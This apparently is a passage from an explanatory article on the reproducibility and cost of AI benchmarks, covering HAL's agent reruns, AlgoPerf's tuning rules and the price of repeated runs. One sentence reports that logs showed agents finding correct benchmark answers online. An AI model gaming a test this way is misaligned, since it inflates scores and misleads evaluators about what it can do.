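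Records don't always explain why two runs score differently, though. The same team reran three models on fourteen tests from HELM and compared its scores with the official ones, question by question. The records exposed two problems. On one test, the two runs had no questions in common because the data software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official replies from a model called Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the new replies contained text. Some smaller disagreements remained, and the format can't always identify a cause when details of how the model was run are missing.

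Hugging Face's own format requires only a dataset, a task and a score, according to its *Hub documentation*. The date, the source and a note about the set-up, such as "no-tools", are optional. Not every setting has to be listed with each score, because the benchmark's page can hold a separate file with instructions for running the test, according to EvalEval, the research coalition behind Every Eval Ever. A "verified" badge on Hugging Face means that the evaluation ran on the company's own computing service with Inspect AI, which is much better evidence than a score somebody typed in. EvalEval's "verified" checkmark shows only that an organisation submitted the result from its own account, not how it got the result.

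Optional fields mostly stay empty. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Their minimum requirement was two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of a reply, plus three more for agents. At least one of these was missing in 96.5% of cases, even though the minimum excludes the seed and the hardware.

These details seem to be missing less because companies keep them secret than because people don't fill in long forms. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that earlier checklists of this kind never became widespread. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the collection had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The developers' results came with none of the basic settings, but the outside evaluators' results came with only 16.6% of them, and outside evaluators have little reason to hide a temperature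 setting. Some settings may also have been left out when contributors copied scores into the collection.

The best reply to that objection is to let the software fill in the form. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that runs tests scored by a language-model judge and saves the command, the full configuration and the versions of its main libraries with every run. Every Eval Ever has converters that read the logs of three popular harnesses, so evaluators who use those harnesses don't have to type anything twice.

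Automatic records won't help with details that a company wants to hide, such as the contents of its training data. A leaderboard can mark those fields as withheld and still list the score, or it can refuse to rank the entry. Refusing can work, as MLPerf gets code and logs from competing chip makers by making both a condition of entry. But it works only if companies want to be on the leaderboard, so a new one with few readers probably can't insist on disclosure.

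### One operator for every entry

An operator who runs every entry doesn't have to ask anyone for the settings. Sotabench and the Open LLM Leaderboard did this for image networks and language models that were already trained. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to agents, where it was much needed. Only two of the paper's nine benchmarks, which cover coding, web browsing, science and customer service, had earlier results for four or more of its chosen models run with the same agent harness.

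HAL accepts any agent that researchers can call through a short Python function. It runs the agent on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours, and logs every call to the model along with its price. HAL's developers used nine models to make 21,730 attempts at tasks, which cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 per attempt.

The results support a common objection to central reruns, that a standard environment favours the systems that suit it. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models did better with an agent harness called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct, so choosing either as the standard would have favoured one company. Cost also depended on the pairing of model and harness. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use scored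 40% for $1,577, while GPT-5 with SeeAct scored 42% for $171.

Kapoor and colleagues also wrote a general-purpose agent harness and compared it with specialised ones. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a short version of SWE-bench Verified. The general one was cheaper in 20 of the 24. Using a single harness would therefore make scores easier to compare but understate what most of the models can do. A leaderboard could instead run at least two harnesses and list each combination of model and harness separately, as HAL does on some benchmarks, but that doubles the cost.

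HAL's first results came from one run of each combination, so they don't show how much results vary between runs. This matters for one of the paper's more surprising findings, that extra reasoning effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. If effort made no difference, chance would produce about 18 such cases, plus any ties. The finding is decent evidence against a large and reliable benefit from more reasoning, but not evidence that it does harm.

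A central operator's mistakes affect everybody. For TAU-bench, a customer-service test, HAL used an agent from the benchmark's official code. After paying for the runs, the team had a language model search the logs, discovered that the agent's prompt contained actual test examples, and had to discard the results. The search also found eight cases on another benchmark in which agents had found the correct answers online. Neither problem would have been visible in a table of scores, so the logs, which HAL publishes, are at least as valuable as the ranking.

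A leaderboard operator can test closed models through the company's servers but can't prevent the company from changing them. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap the weights behind a model's name without notice. Companies also withdraw old models. Lushtaku and colleagues note that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which several benchmarks have used as the judge. Central reruns can therefore include closed models, but their scores apply only to the date of the test. If the operator saves every answer, other people can still rescore the answers after the model is withdrawn.

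### Equal tuning budgets

If an entrant chose its settings through a very long search, rerunning the entry will reproduce the advantage gained from that search. MLCommons designed AlgoPerf, its competition for training methods, to prevent such an advantage.

MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* specifies a standard machine with eight V100 GPUs, each with 16 gigabytes of memory. The organisers did all the runs themselves. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) explains that entrants could change the rule for updating the weights, its starting state, the selection of training examples and the batch size, but not the network, the dataset or the target. The score depended on how quickly a method reached the target on eight tasks, ranging from translation to reconstructing MRI scans.

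AlgoPerf has two sets of rules for tuning. Under external tuning, an entrant supplies a range of hyperparameters, or a list of five settings, that must be the same for every task. The organisers try five settings and count only the fastest, as though the entrant had five machines working in parallel. They run this procedure five times with new seeds and take the median, so each task needs 25 runs. Under self-tuning, the method gets a single attempt and any tuning counts towards its measured time, but the time limit is three times as long. The organisers also run this procedure five times.

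Besides the eight tasks, every method had to train six modified versions that the organisers chose after entries closed. The number of runs was therefore

external tuning: 11 methods × 14 tasks × 25 runs = 3,850

self-tuning: 6 methods × 14 tasks × 5 runs = 420

Both counts include the organisers' baseline. In total the runs took about 49,240 hours on the eight-GPU machine, or 394,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, scoring one external-tuning entry would cost nearly $28,000.

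A method based on Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer like Muon and Soap, won the external-tuning contest, training about 28% faster than a well-tuned baseline similar to AdamW. The self-tuning winner, Schedule Free AdamW, was about 8% faster than the self-tuning baseline. It was also about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline on the seven tasks that both completed, even though that baseline had five tries at each.

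The repeats were clearly worthwhile on one task, training ResNet-50. Shampoo, the baseline and a third method each reached the target at least once in five studies, but none reached it the three times the rules require. With a single study, which of them passed would have depended on luck.

Even with equal tuning, differences in code could affect the results. Entrants could use JAX or PyTorch, which have different default starting weights and calculate GELU, a common function, differently. Early versions of the tasks differed in speed between the frameworks by up to 60%. After a lot of engineering, most of the differences were within 12%. The self-tuning winner ran in PyTorch and its baseline in JAX, so its 8% lead is smaller than the gap that could remain on a single task. The faster framework varies by task, so the average gap should be smaller than 12%, but the 8% lead is still much less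 secure than Shampoo's 28%.

The ranking also depended on the scoring rules. An externally tuned version of Schedule Free AdamW scored 0.708, second to Shampoo's 0.778, although the two were almost equally fast on average. Without the six modified tasks, the scores would have been 0.774 and 0.778. Schedule Free AdamW lost its points on a chemistry task because it took more than four times as long on the modified version as the fastest method, a third entry called CASPR. The size of Shampoo's lead therefore depended partly on which other methods were entered.

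Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest reducing the compute needed for future entries by replacing the six modified tasks with one or two ordinary ones and cutting the repeats from five to three. The cut in repeats alone would reduce the number of runs by 40%. With ten tasks in all, an external-tuning entry would need 150 runs instead of 350.

### The price of a spread

Neither HAL nor AlgoPerf measures how much a score would change if another team reimplemented the same method. Measuring that would require several implementations of each entry.

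This is affordable on a cheap benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues report an average cost of $13 to evaluate one agent on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. But Hugging Face estimates that PaperBench, in which an agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500.

| Plan | Runs | ScienceAgentBench | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | $13 | $9,500 |
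| Five repeats | 5 | $65 | $47,500 |
| Three set-ups, five repeats of each | 15 | $195 | $142,500 |
| The same for twenty entries | 300 | $3,900 | $2.85 million |

Benchmarks that train models are expensive because of the training runs. The Well, a collection of physics simulations and similar data, requires 12 hours of training on an H100 chip for each combination of 16 datasets and five learning rates. Running each combination once takes 960 hours and costs about $2,400. Using five seeds would take 4,800 hours and cost about $12,000.

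A leaderboard with a small budget should usually vary the implementation before it adds repeats. With the example spreads from the first section, the average of one run from each of three implementations has a standard deviation of 0.34 points. The average of fifteen runs of one implementation has a standard deviation of 0.51 and takes five times as much computing. For a finished language model, a new implementation may just be another prompt or harness. For a training method, somebody has to write the code again, and their wages could easily exceed the GPU bill.

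Three results can improve an average, but they are too few to measure the spread of scores. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. If the spread is similar for all entries, a leaderboard can estimate it for all of them together by rerunning ten entries once each, with a different set-up every time. This narrows the range to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate. The ten extra runs would cost $130 on ScienceAgentBench and $95,000 on PaperBench.

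Repeated runs can also show how consistent an agent is, which an average score hides. Hugging Face gives the example of TAU-bench, where an agent's score can fall from 60% to 25% when it has to succeed in all eight runs of a task. If the agent had an independent 60% chance of success on every run of every task, the score would fall below 2%. It must therefore solve some tasks almost every time and others rarely, which is useful to know before trusting it with customers.

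Shorter tests can free up computing for some of the extra runs. Hugging Face cites research in which HELM gave nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing. Running fifteen set-ups on a test a hundredth as long would take less than a sixth of the computing of one full run, though such a short test can't distinguish between close scores. Agent benchmarks can be shortened by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 before the ranking becomes less reliable, so fifteen runs would still take as much computing as four to eight full ones. There is no general method for shortening benchmarks that involve training models.

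At these prices, a rule that every entrant must supply fifteen runs would exclude most small teams. AlgoPerf avoided this by having the organisers do the computing, but the organisers then need funding. Hugging Face calculates that eight runs of every combination would have raised HAL's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. By April 2026 HAL had stopped evaluating new models while it worked on reliability.

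Sharing saved answers would reduce costs, since a company, a university group and an auditor may now each pay for the same evaluation. A leaderboard can also concentrate its spending on the entries whose order people care about. Hugging Face describes a version of HELM that gives every model a cheap test and only the leaders the full one. If twenty teams had entered PaperBench, three fresh runs for each of the top five would cost $142,500, a twentieth of the cost of fifteen runs for every team. The leaderboard should replace the original scores with the fresh ones, not average the two, because those five entries probably reached the top partly by luck.
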